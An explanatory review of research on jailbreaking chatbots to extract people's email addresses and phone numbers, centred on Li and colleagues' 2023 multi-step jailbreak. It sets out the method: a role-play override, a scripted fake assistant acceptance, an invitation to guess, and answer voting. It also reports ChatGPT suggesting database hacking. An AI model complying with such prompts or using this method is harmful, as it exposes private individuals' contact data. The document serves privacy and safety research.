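# Extracting personal data from ChatGPT with multi-step jailbreak prompts

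## What did the 2023 study test?

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether two chatbots would give people's personal data to a stranger who asked for it. The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT and the New Bing, which Microsoft had built into its search engine. Both run on large language models, which learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Much of that text comes from the public web, where people's names often appear beside their email addresses and phone numbers. Researchers call data that can be used to identify or contact a particular person personally identifiable information, or PII.

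ChatGPT usually refused when asked directly for a named person's contact details, so the study tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer questions it has been trained to refuse. A multi-step jailbreak extracted more than half of the email addresses in the study's easiest sample, but only 4% of the university professors' addresses. The New Bing gave the correct address for 47 of 50 professors without a jailbreak.

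The seven authors worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Peking University, the University of Illinois and the University of Notre Dame. They posted the first version in April 2023, and the paper came out that December in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. On 30 March, while they were still testing, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of data about people in Italy, partly because it saw no proper legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT there. Liguori and Foco (2023) report both the order and the block in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*.

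### Memory and refusal

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that this text "may incidentally include personal information". The developer then trains the model further to decline some requests. According to OpenAI (2025), these include requests for private personal information, even when that information is already online.

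OpenAI also maintains that its models keep no copies of their training text, only numerical parameters adjusted during training. A model can still use those parameters to reproduce a passage word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* using GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. They generated 200,000 passages with each of three methods, then looked for passages that were likely memorized. The most useful sign was that GPT-2 assigned a passage a high probability while a smaller model or an ordinary compression program predicted it poorly. They searched the web for 1,800 high-ranking passages, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. Of the 1,800, 604 were memorized text. Of those 604, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half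 for private individuals and half for businesses.

In that attack, Carlini and colleagues collected whatever the model produced. This proves that a model can leak somebody's phone number, but it is of little use to a person who wants a particular number. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, therefore distinguished memorization from association. A model has memorized an address if a sequence from its training data prompts it to produce that address. It can associate the address with its owner if an attacker who has never seen the training data can write a prompt that gets the address, usually from the owner's name.

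They measured both abilities on GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a large archive of emails from the energy company Enron. From that archive they took 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses. When they gave the largest model the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came just before an address, it completed 285 of the addresses (8.80%) correctly. When they gave it only a name in a simple question or label, it never got more than one of the 3,238 right.

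One prompt, laid out like the header of a quoted email, did better, recovering 40 addresses, or 1.24%. The same prompt recovered only 0.19% of a comparison set of addresses missing from the training data, so the model had probably memorized some of the 40 and reproduced them when prompted with the familiar layout. Huang and colleagues concluded that the risk to any specific person was low, because an attacker who already has the text before an address can read on and find the address there. They added that larger models might recover more.

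GPT-2 and GPT-Neo continue text and were never trained to refuse questions, whereas ChatGPT refused to reveal personal data it might have memorized. Li and colleagues, who now included Jie Huang, tested whether a prompt could get past that refusal and whether the data ChatGPT then gave was accurate.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the study has the access of an ordinary user: they type a prompt and read the reply. They know a person's name and organisation, and want an email address or phone number. The goal is to find a prompt p such that

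f(p) = s

where f is the chatbot and s is the private string. Suppose that Marta Ellison works at the Northfield Institute (both invented) and that her address is mellison@northfield.example. The attack succeeds if a question about Ellison brings back a reply with that address in it.

Carlini and colleagues had used a similar definition for a more powerful attacker, calling a string s extractable if there is some opening text c after which s is the model's most probable continuation. Their attacker could also get the model's probability for any text, and needed these probabilities to rank candidates. The attacker in the 2023 study sees only the generated text, where a memorized address looks the same as a made-up one.

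This attacker also has no training text to feed in, so the study tests association, the ability that GPT-Neo almost entirely lacked. The test is looser than the earlier one in how the model chooses tokens. Huang and colleagues normally had the model pick the most probable next token, which gives the same answer on every run. Li and colleagues left ChatGPT at its default setting, which draws each token partly at random. The same p can therefore return the right address on one run and a wrong one on the next, so f(p) = s is best read as an event with some probability.

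### Whose data

The researchers took their test cases from the Enron archive and university web pages. They tested every case on ChatGPT and a smaller selection on the New Bing.

| Sample | ChatGPT | New Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent Enron addresses (ending in @enron.com) | 88 | 20 |
| Infrequent Enron addresses (other domains) | 100 | 20 |
| Enron phone numbers | 300 | none |
| Computer science professors' email addresses | 50 | 50 |
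| Computer science professors' phone numbers | 50 | 50 |

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put Enron's emails on the web during its investigation of the company, according to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015), and the archive holds about half a million messages from some 150 people, most of them senior managers. The archive is useful to privacy researchers because the data is real, but a test on it exposes very little that isn't already public. Huang and colleagues had given that reason for using it. The archive is also part of the Pile, so other developers had probably trained on it.

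Huang and colleagues had left out @enron.com addresses because most follow the pattern firstname.lastname, so a model can build one from a person's name without having memorized it. Li and colleagues kept these addresses as a separate sample and acknowledge that success there may reflect the pattern rather than memorization.

Li and colleagues collected the professors' details by hand from public pages. These details are closer to what a real attacker would want, and the researchers call this the more realistic scenario. They chose not to release the list, even though the pages are public.

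These results don't establish what was in ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI had not published that data, and Li and colleagues say they could not confirm whether it contained the details they asked for. Earlier researchers could check, because OpenAI compared Carlini's candidates with GPT-2's training text and anyone can search the Pile. The best evidence Li and colleagues had came from a side experiment, in which they asked ChatGPT for the full text of 50 emails from one Enron sender. It mostly failed, but it reproduced one long message verbatim. That is good evidence that the Enron archive, or at least some copy of that message, was in the training data, but it isn't evidence about the professors' pages. If ChatGPT gets a professor's address wrong, the page may never have been in its training data, or the model may have been trained on the page without learning to connect the name with the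 address.

### How the authors scored the answers

A script searched each reply for the first string formatted as an email address or phone number. If it found one, the answer counted as parsed, whether right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of all people tested for whom the final answer was correct. Because replies vary from run to run, the researchers also sampled five per person and reported Hit@5, the share of people for whom at least one was correct.

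Take four invented employees of the Northfield Institute:

- For Ellison, the final answer is her real address, which also turns up among her five samples.
- For Orme, the final answer is a wrong address, but one of the five samples has the right one.
- For Voss, the final answer and all five samples are wrong addresses.
- For Hale, the chatbot declines every time.

Three of the four final answers are parsed. Accuracy is one in four, or 25%, and Hit@5 is two in four, or 50%.

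Voss and Hale both count as failures, but the chatbot gave a wrong answer for Voss and refused to answer for Hale, so Hale's case doesn't show whether it could have answered correctly. The parsed count distinguishes these cases only roughly, since a reply of "I don't know" also goes unparsed. Hit@5 is a generous measure because an attacker with five candidate addresses for Orme still has to work out which one is his.

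Phone numbers were so much harder to extract that the study also measured partial success, counting an answer if it shared an unbroken run of at least six digits with the true number. The numbers were American, with a three-digit area code, a three-digit exchange code and four final digits, and the six matching digits were usually the two codes. If Ellison's number is 212-555-0142 and the chatbot gives 212-555-0187, the answer counts, even though a caller would reach someone else. Colleagues in one building may well share both codes, so a partial match can reflect information about the institution without any about the person.

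### Which systems, and when

The authors tested ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, in March 2023 through OpenAI's interface for software developers, not the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes it as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". The version available that month was almost certainly gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 13 September 2024 for that version and 23 October 2026 for the gpt-3.5-turbo name. The authors also ran a smaller set of the same tests on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, three chat models that other researchers can still download.

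The researchers tested the New Bing from 20 March to 10 May 2023, with its tone set to "creative", and could not tell which version they were using. They used only direct prompts, which are plain questions without a jailbreak. In one further task, they gave it only an organisation's email domain and asked it to list people there with their email addresses.

The New Bing and ChatGPT ran on different models, although the paper's abstract describes the New Bing as "enhanced by ChatGPT". Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the New Bing had been running for the previous five weeks on GPT-4, the more capable successor to ChatGPT's original model (Fortune, 2023). Because the two chatbots differed in both model and web access, a gap between their scores is not enough to determine how much the search engine contributed.

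## How did the multi-step prompt overcome refusals, and what did it recover?

### Three ways of asking

Li and colleagues put the same question to ChatGPT in three ways. The direct prompt was just the question, with the person's name and organisation filled in. The single jailbreak prompt added a jailbreak before the question. The multi-step jailbreak prompt also included a reply the researchers wrote in ChatGPT's name.

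Both jailbreak conditions used the same role-play instruction from a Reddit post, which tells ChatGPT it is running in a mode without its usual restrictions. For the single jailbreak prompt, the researchers first sent this text alone and collected ChatGPT's real reply. They then sent the text, the reply and the direct question together. ChatGPT still refused many of these requests, and sometimes it suggested hacking a database instead of refusing or answering.

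The multi-step prompt is a single request containing a made-up conversation. A program using ChatGPT through the developer interface sent the whole conversation with each request, labeling each message as written by the user or by ChatGPT. The program could therefore send a conversation that had never taken place. The researchers wrote all three messages in the request: the jailbreak, an acceptance of it in ChatGPT's name, and the question. After the question, they added a sentence encouraging ChatGPT to guess if it did not know the answer or had ethical objections to giving it.

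The idea of using steps came from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in stages before answering. The resemblance is loose because the researchers wrote all the steps before ChatGPT responded.

The multi-step prompt differs from the single jailbreak in two ways, the scripted acceptance and the invitation to guess. The researchers never tested them separately, which would have taken two more conditions: a scripted acceptance without the invitation, and ChatGPT's real reply with it. The two changes probably deal with different obstacles. The scripted acceptance should make a refusal less likely. The invitation to guess does too, but it also leads ChatGPT to make up an address when it would otherwise have answered "I don't know." A rise in parsed answers therefore overstates how many refusals the prompt overcame.

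### Picking one of five answers

Since ChatGPT's replies varied from run to run, the researchers also tried two ways of choosing one address from five replies.

The researchers used two methods to choose one address from ChatGPT's replies. The first was a multiple-choice question. They gave ChatGPT its own candidate addresses, asked which was correct, again invited it to guess, and took the first address in its reply. The second was a majority vote, in which the most frequent address won and a random draw settled ties. For example, if three of the five replies about Marta Ellison give mellison@northfield.example and the other two give two different addresses, mellison@northfield.example wins.

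Li and colleagues call this step "response verification", although neither method checks an address against anything outside ChatGPT. Voting works when the model gives the right address more often than any single wrong one. If all five candidates are wrong, voting still selects one of them.

### What ChatGPT gave

Each cell in the table shows the number of parsed answers, followed by the number of correct ones.

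| Sample | Direct | Single jailbreak | Multi-step | Multi-step with multiple choice | Multi-step with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent Enron addresses (88) | 0 / 0 | 46 / 26 | 85 / 37 | 83 / 51 | 83 / 52 |
| Infrequent Enron addresses (100) | 1 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 98 / 0 |
| Professors' addresses (50) | 1 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 48 / 2 | 44 / 2 | 44 / 2 |
| Enron phone numbers (300) | 0 / 0 | 77 / 0 | 101 / 0 | 101 / 0 | 101 / 0 |
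| Professors' phone numbers (50) | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 |

On the frequent Enron addresses, the multi-step prompt raised accuracy from 30% to 42% by getting many more answers, though a smaller share of them were right. The single jailbreak produced 46 parsed answers, of which 26 (57%) were correct, while the multi-step prompt produced 85, of which 37 (44%) were correct. More answers with a higher error rate may still suit a spammer, who loses little when a message bounces, but they are less suitable for somebody who needs to reach a particular person.

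The attack did less well on the other two email samples. For the infrequent Enron addresses, parsed answers rose from 50 with the single jailbreak to 97 with the multi-step prompt, but all 97 were wrong. Taking five samples per person produced no correct addresses either. For the professors, parsed answers rose from 10 to 48, but only two were correct in each case, and Hit@5 stayed at 14%, or seven professors. Refusals had therefore blocked very few correct addresses for professors, at least in reply to this question.

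ChatGPT never gave a complete, correct phone number. The multi-step prompt got a number for only 34% of the Enron sample and 40% of the professors, but it got an email address for at least 96% of the people in each email sample. Li and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT treated phone numbers as more sensitive than email addresses.

Partial matches, of six digits or more, rose for professors from two with the single jailbreak to seven with the multi-step prompt, and to 16 over five samples. For the Enron numbers they fell from 12 to eight, and from 32 to 13 over five samples, even though ChatGPT gave more numbers. The multi-step prompt produced more fully correct answers than the single jailbreak only for the frequent Enron addresses.

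On that same sample, the selection step raised the number of correct answers from 37 to 51 with multiple choice and to 52 with voting, for a best accuracy of 59%. In both runs, 69 people had the right address somewhere among their five sampled responses, so voting found it about three times in four. Voting also made the answers more reliable, with 52 of 83 correct, or 63%.

The researchers did not try voting with the single jailbreak. Its Hit@5 was 61%, about twice its accuracy, so voting would probably have helped it too. The 59% is partly a result of asking five times, so comparing it with the single jailbreak's 30% exaggerates the effect of the scripted acceptance and the invitation to guess. Selecting among the answers made no difference for the professors.

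In three places the paper's text and its tables disagree:

- According to the text, ChatGPT "refuses to generate any personal information with direct prompts". Yet direct prompts have a Hit@5 of 7.95% on the frequent Enron addresses, which is seven people out of 88. If each reply had a 1.6% chance of containing the right address, five tries would give about that figure, and a single round of 88 questions would come back empty roughly one time in four. Refusal was very likely on any one attempt, but an attacker could ask again.
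- The authors describe the single jailbreak, like the direct prompt, as incapable of recovering personal data. It recovered 26 Enron addresses and two professors' addresses.
- They put the gain from the selection step at 10%. The table shows 16 points for multiple choice and 17 for voting.

This doesn't change how the prompts rank on the frequent addresses, but it suggests that ChatGPT refused less consistently in 2023, and that the plain jailbreak worked better, than the text implies.

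### The same prompt on open models

Li and colleagues took one reply per person from each of the three open models, which have about seven billion parameters each, and had the models always choose the most probable token. None of the models gave a correct email address when prompted directly. With the multi-step prompt, Llama 2 gave 28 parsed answers for the 88 frequent Enron addresses and got eight right, Vicuna gave 59 and got three right, and Guanaco gave three, all wrong. Each model also got one of the 50 professors' addresses right, but none gave a correct complete phone number.

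Vicuna answered twice as often as Llama 2 but was right less than half as often, so the model that answered more was again less reliable. The results support the claim that the prompt made three small models from 2023 more likely to answer. This is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that it applies to most current language models. All three descend from Meta's Llama models, and the researchers did not run the single jailbreak on them for comparison.

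### Have refusals held since?

A chatbot that doesn't give an address may be refusing, or it may not have the address. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PIG*, avoided this ambiguity by testing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two commercial models from 2024, on data the models could certainly read. They put made-up records, such as bank account numbers and driver's licence numbers, in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's first message. Then they asked for one of the records as an outsider would.

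Both models refused 91.4% of plain requests. When the system prompt also told them to follow a privacy policy and never disclose the data, they refused every request. The researchers then tried a range of jailbreaks, including their own, PIG. The table shows the share of requests that returned the correct record.

| Request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, defensive prompt | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.5, defensive prompt |
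|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.6% | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| PIG jailbreak | 97.1% | 77.1% | 85.7% | 31.4% |

All the percentages for these two models are multiples of 1/35, which suggests only 35 questions per condition. The differences here are large enough to be credible even with so few questions. A sentence or two of instructions blocked all the plain requests and reduced the jailbreak's success on Claude 3.5 by more than half, but GPT-4o still output most of the records.

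Like the 2023 attack, PIG shows the model a history of compliance that never happened. It places several invented exchanges before the real question, and in each one an assistant reveals another person's made-up data. A program then repeatedly changes words in these exchanges, guided by an open model's internal calculations, and the researchers reuse the successful versions on commercial models.

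The program stops as soon as a reply contains anything that looks like personal data, whether or not it is correct. The success rates in the table count only replies that contain the correct record. Wang and colleagues also report a much looser measure for email addresses, which counts any reply containing an ending such as ".com".

The researchers asked four small open models for real Enron addresses, but not GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, and the strict and loose measures gave very different results. Without example addresses in the prompt, PIG reduced refusals to zero and every reply contained an email ending, but none of the addresses was correct. Almost the same thing happened with ChatGPT and the infrequent Enron addresses in 2023. With five example pairs of names and addresses, PIG succeeded 41% to 62.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 9.5% to 47% for plain requests. The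 examples also show a model what the addresses look like, so fewer refusals can't explain all of the improvement.

A refusal doesn't always keep the data private. Wang and colleagues print a Llama 2 reply that contains a person's private key, followed by an apology and a statement that the model could not share the key.

Their tables list the plain requests as "Prefix" and credit the method to the 2023 multi-step jailbreak paper by Li and colleagues. But the prompts are plain questions and unfinished sentences of the kind that Li and colleagues used as their baseline. This later team did not run the multi-step prompt, so the 91.4% refusal rate doesn't show how GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 would respond to it.

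Automated scoring has made newer results harder to interpret. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 125,000 replies from five models, using 55 jailbreak methods to ask for 70 kinds of personal data about 50 people from the Enron archive. Other AI models judged whether each reply disclosed private information, and they disagreed widely. Some counted advice on where to find the data as a leak, while others counted only the data itself.

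People also labelled a sample of 350 replies. A majority vote of 12 safety classifiers matched those labels 51% of the time, no better than chance, and the best single AI judge matched them 80% of the time. The labellers marked 218 of the 350 replies as disclosures, but as far as Nakka and colleagues know, the requested details were never in the Enron archive. Many of the "disclosures" may therefore be invented. In the 2023 study's terms, they would be parsed answers, with no evidence that any was correct.

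Whether newer models refuse also depends on how a request looks. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether AI agents would link anonymised records to real people. When the task involved a named target, GPT-5 refused 25% of the cases built on locations and timestamps but only about 5% of those built on traits and preferences. The paper suggests that the location cases may have looked more like surveillance. Claude 4.5 almost never refused. Linking records is a different task from asking for an email address, but the results show that a model can refuse one method of identifying a person and accept another.

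OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give scores for personal-data requests only up to the end of 2025. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, which included personal data. It then switched to harder conversations based on cases that earlier models had handled badly. On these, according to the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Instant gave an acceptable reply to every personal-data request and GPT-5.2 Thinking to 96.6%, up from 93.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI also reported a perfect score for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model. These scores count replies that stay within OpenAI's policy, so they are not refusal rates.

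They also don't measure jailbreaks that target personal data. The GPT-5 card's jailbreak test covers crime, violence, abuse and sexual content, and the GPT-5.2 card gives a single jailbreak score for all categories together. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) no longer include a personal-data category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers only biological, violent and cyber risks. The improvement may well carry over to requests for someone's phone number.

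### Checks outside the model

Li and colleagues regard refusal training as nearly contradictory, because developers also train the model to follow instructions, and a role-play jailbreak is an instruction. They propose two further checks for deployed models, though they did not build or test either. In the first, a separate model reads each request and rejects it if the user seems to want something illegal or unethical. The second checks the finished reply for private information before the user sees it.

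A separate classifier that checked requests could plausibly have caught the 2023 attack. The last message still asked for a named person's contact details, however elaborate the invented history before it, and the classifier would not have been a participant in that conversation. A check on replies could also have caught the attack, since the researchers' script found text formatted as an address in 85 of 88 replies.

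A private person's address looks the same as one for the Northfield Institute's press office. A filter that blocks both would make a chatbot worse at ordinary tasks, but separating them would require information about whose address it is and whether the owner wants strangers to have it. Encoded text can also get past a filter. Nakka and colleagues found that some AI judges misread encoded replies, so they gave their own system decoding tools.

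OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes classifiers, already in use when the study began, that detect content likely to break its rules, along with warnings, suspensions or bans for users who repeatedly send such prompts. These measures deter repeat offenders, but they can come after the user has already received a reply. The safeguards for GPT-5.6 act sooner. Some classifiers monitor the model as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway, while others scan certain conversations and block unsafe output in real time. OpenAI describes these mainly as protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they may do little to stop the model from revealing a professor's phone number.

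OpenAI has also changed its refusal training. It acknowledges that training a model either to help or to refuse makes the model brittle when users hide their intent, and since GPT-5 it has trained its models to judge whether the answer itself would be safe. This suits personal data fairly well, because a home address is just as private inside a role-play as outside one.

Li and colleagues also advise developers to remove or anonymise personal data before training, and OpenAI says it filters its training data to reduce personal information. A jailbreak cannot make a model recall an email address it never learned, but it can still get the model to guess one. The guess may be right if the person's company builds every address from first and last names.

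## Were the email addresses remembered or guessed?

ChatGPT's only substantial success in the 2023 study was with the frequent Enron addresses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may have built these from people's names, since most follow the pattern firstname.lastname@enron.com. Besides the person's name, their question supplied the second half of the address through what the paper calls the domain, which could be a company's name, its email domain or its website. A question that gives a full name and mentions Enron contains almost every letter of a standard Enron address, although Li and colleagues say that their prompts shared no text with the answers.

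ChatGPT's failure on the infrequent addresses doesn't show whether it remembered or guessed the frequent ones. It may memorize only the addresses it sees most often, or it may apply Enron's naming rule, since the frequent addresses are also the ones with a fixed format. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to test some frequent addresses in unpredictable formats, or some rare ones at enron.com.

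Li and colleagues could have run a simpler check by comparing ChatGPT with a short script that joins each first and last name with a dot and adds @enron.com, but they did not. If 60% of the 88 addresses follow this rule, the script would have got 53 right, one more than ChatGPT's best score. If ChatGPT got several addresses right that the script would have missed because they contain unexpected initials, nicknames or numbers, it had probably memorized them.

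### Whole emails

The side experiment on email text gives better evidence of memorization. ChatGPT reproduced one long message, about 140 words of advice on planning a business trip. The request contained only the sender, recipient, date, subject line and message number, which aren't enough to work out the text. ChatGPT also nearly reproduced two short messages, but it added a time to one and left out a sentence with a phone number from the other.

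These were exceptions. Across the 50 emails, with five replies each, the multi-step prompt scored 12.35% on ROUGE-1, the share of the real email's words that also appear in the reply. Plain requests scored almost as high, at 11.60%, and any two English emails share many common words. On BLEU-4, which measures matching runs of up to four words, the multi-step prompt scored 0.14%. Leaving out the message number, the one detail unique to each email, didn't lower the ROUGE-1 score, so ChatGPT was not using it to find the text.

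The plain request did best on one of Li and colleagues' measures, which scored how well the replies matched the names, email addresses and phone numbers in the real emails. It got 5.62%, against 2.44% for the multi-step prompt, because ChatGPT repeated email addresses already in the question.

### How much of the answer is in the prompt?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, propose a way to measure this problem. Their cue overlap is the share of the target data that someone could read off the prompt:

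c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here s is the target, p is the prompt, LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters they share, and |s| is the length of s. The calculation ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, Luo and colleagues drop the ending (such as .com), score the parts before and after the @ separately, and average the two scores, weighted by the length of each part.

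Suppose Marta Ellison has a work address, mellison@northfield.example, and a private one, kestrel42@harbour.example. The table shows the overlap for two versions of a question about her.

| Question | Address | Before the @ | After the @ | Cue overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is Marta Ellison's email address at the Northfield Institute? | mellison@northfield.example | 7 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 17/18 = 0.94 |
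| What is Marta Ellison's email address? | mellison@northfield.example | 7 of 8 | 2 of 10 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| What is Marta Ellison's email address at the Northfield Institute? | kestrel42@harbour.example | 2 of 9 | 2 of 7 | 4/16 = 0.25 |

If a model returns the private address, that address almost certainly appeared in text the model had processed. Returning the work address is weaker evidence of this, especially when the question names the institute. A standard Enron address gets the full score of 1 if the question gives the person's name and mentions Enron.

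Luo and colleagues applied the measure to three multilingual mGPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models' training data is public, so the researchers could check whether each address was in it. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages and tested for memorization and association.

Given the 100 tokens that came before an address in the training data, the largest model recovered 527 addresses, or 1.08%. The average overlap was 0.90 for these and 0.50 for the addresses it missed. It recovered almost none of the addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Phone numbers showed the same tendency, often because the preceding text contained a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

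Association was even rarer, with prompts built around a person's name, some of which also gave a phone number, recovering 172 addresses from the largest model, a rate of 0.06%. Of those, 143 were Gmail addresses, and on average 95% of the part before the @ could be taken from the prompt. When the prompt gave only the name, the model recovered no address whose overlap with the prompt was below 0.36, the average for the whole set.

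Luo and colleagues also ran the comparison that the 2023 study lacked. They collected 16,826 further cases whose email addresses were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model got these addresses right about as often as the ones it had trained on, which is strong evidence that most of its correct answers were guesses.

The result may not carry over to ChatGPT. The mGPT models are based on the designs of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and none is a chatbot. The contrast was also weaker when Luo and colleagues repeated the test on Enron addresses with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The 333 addresses GPT-J completed from the preceding text had an average overlap of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for those it missed.

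High overlap doesn't rule out memorization either. A model may have memorized mellison@northfield.example even though it could also have guessed it. The test excludes addresses the model could have guessed, so for a company like Enron it discards most of the evidence.

### Checking answers against the training data

Another approach is to prompt the model without asking about a particular person, then check its output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) did this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model Li and colleagues had tested. They found a kind of prompt that made it stop writing in its chat style and produce text like that in its training data. They then searched nine terabytes of public web text for matches, counting only passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word.

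The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. They also checked 15,000 of the outputs for personal data, and 16.9% contained details, such as email addresses or phone numbers, that also appeared in the web text. When an output seemed to contain personal data, the data was real 85.8% of the time.

The prompts contained no names, so ChatGPT could not have built these details from them. It had clearly memorized some people's contact details, but its refusals and ordinary replies had hidden this. With normal prompts, only 0.02% of its output matched the web text, a smaller share than for the smallest model of its kind in the study. But the attacker could not choose whose details came out, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT could connect a given professor's name with an address.

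Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and gave the company 90 days to respond before they published. They said the attack did not work on any other production model they had tried.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, could check the models' output against their actual training data. They tested seven open models trained on the Pile, including GPT-J, and compared the output with 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Pile's Enron emails. In one test, they prompted GPT-J 5,000 times with an email header whose fields were all blank, and it produced an average of 374 different real addresses. These made up 7.5% of all the addresses it wrote, and the rest were invented or from outside the Enron emails.

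Larger models leaked more. In the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size, the number of real email addresses rose from six at 160 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion. Repetition in the training data mattered even more. The table shows the share of email addresses and phone numbers that appeared in the output of at least one of the 63 runs.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
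|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

Makhlouf and colleagues concede that a model could have produced a real address by following Enron's address format. The people whose addresses appear most often are probably Enron employees, so the most frequent addresses may also be the most likely to follow that format, as in the 2023 study.

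The phone numbers are stronger evidence of memorization because nobody can work out a phone number from a name. A model that knows the company's area and exchange codes will sometimes guess the last four digits correctly, but it should guess rare numbers as often as common ones. The models recovered the most common numbers almost 20 times as often as those that appeared once, which suggests memorization.

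Makhlouf and colleagues count both remembered and guessed addresses as leaks, since either way a real person's address is exposed. Luo and colleagues argue that counting guesses exaggerates the privacy risk. How the model got the address makes no difference to the person who receives the unwanted email, but it matters to a developer, who can delete a memorized address from the training data but can't delete the naming convention that lets the model guess one.

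### Does the exact wording matter?

If a model has memorized a passage, changing its words should make the address in it harder to recover. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested this with English web pages from the Pile. They gave seven open models the 200 tokens before a piece of contact data, first in English and then translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German. Web searches for a sample of the translations found no copies.

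Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model, gave 328 of the 4,695 email addresses when the passages were in English and 227 when they were translated into Spanish, which is 69.2% as many. For models trained mainly on English, the figure was at most 16.7%. Translation leaves people's and companies' names unchanged, so a model could still guess some addresses from them. Phone numbers are again a better test of memory, and one multilingual model gave up to 28.6% as many of them after translation as before.

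Rewording the English passages cut the email leaks to between a quarter and a third of the original number when the passages stayed in English, and to about a tenth when they were also translated. The reworded passages kept the general meaning but changed the sentence structure and the order in which people and organisations appeared. If the models had built the addresses purely from names, rewording should have mattered much less. Most likely, they had memorized many of these addresses along with the surrounding text. An attacker who knows only a name, as in the 2023 study, does not have that text.

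### Can fine-tuning bring addresses back?

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could recover email addresses it had apparently forgotten. They used fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a company's model further on their own examples. After fine-tuning on only ten Enron names and addresses, GPT-3.5 gave the correct address for 69.9% of 1,000 other people. OpenAI acknowledged the finding.

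Chen and colleagues interpret this as the recovery of forgotten data. But ten examples may be enough to teach a model to answer every name with firstname.lastname@enron.com. They recognised the problem and repeated their experiment without Enron's own addresses, but only on GPT-2. They had trained GPT-2 on the Enron emails and then on Wikipedia articles, so that it would forget the emails.

| Model and addresses | Examples | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after |
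|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, all Enron addresses | 30 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| GPT-2 XL, other domains only | 30 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| GPT-3.5, Enron addresses | 10 | 0% (with a jailbreak) | 69.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7b, Enron addresses | 100 | 0% (with a jailbreak) | 0% |

Most of GPT-2's improvement disappeared once the company's addresses were excluded. The remaining 3.71% is still about 20 times the earlier rate, so fine-tuning probably did help recover some memorized addresses.

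Fine-tuning also taught the model which domain to use. When all 50 examples were Yahoo addresses, nearly 90% of the addresses GPT-2 predicted were at Yahoo. Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning on addresses from the training data with fine-tuning on addresses the model had never seen, and only the first brought GPT-2's internal activations back to their earlier state. This supports the memory explanation, but the comparison measured activations, not how many addresses the model recovered.

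There is no such control for GPT-3.5, so we can't tell how much of the 69.9% was memory. The jailbreak results suggest that much of it came from the naming rule. Chen and colleagues' jailbreaks got no Enron addresses from GPT-3.5, and the addresses in the replies were mostly at other domains. Li and colleagues had got 42% from a model of the same name with a single multi-step prompt. The jailbreaks and model versions may have differed, but Li and colleagues also gave the domain in their question, while Chen and colleagues gave only the person's name.

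The LLaMA-2 result is harder to explain, because the model gave an address 98.2% of the time and was never right. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had left the Enron emails out of LLaMA-2's training data, since Meta says it removed data from some sites with a lot of personal information. But if fine-tuning teaches the format, a hundred examples should have let LLaMA-2 guess many of the addresses without having memorized them.

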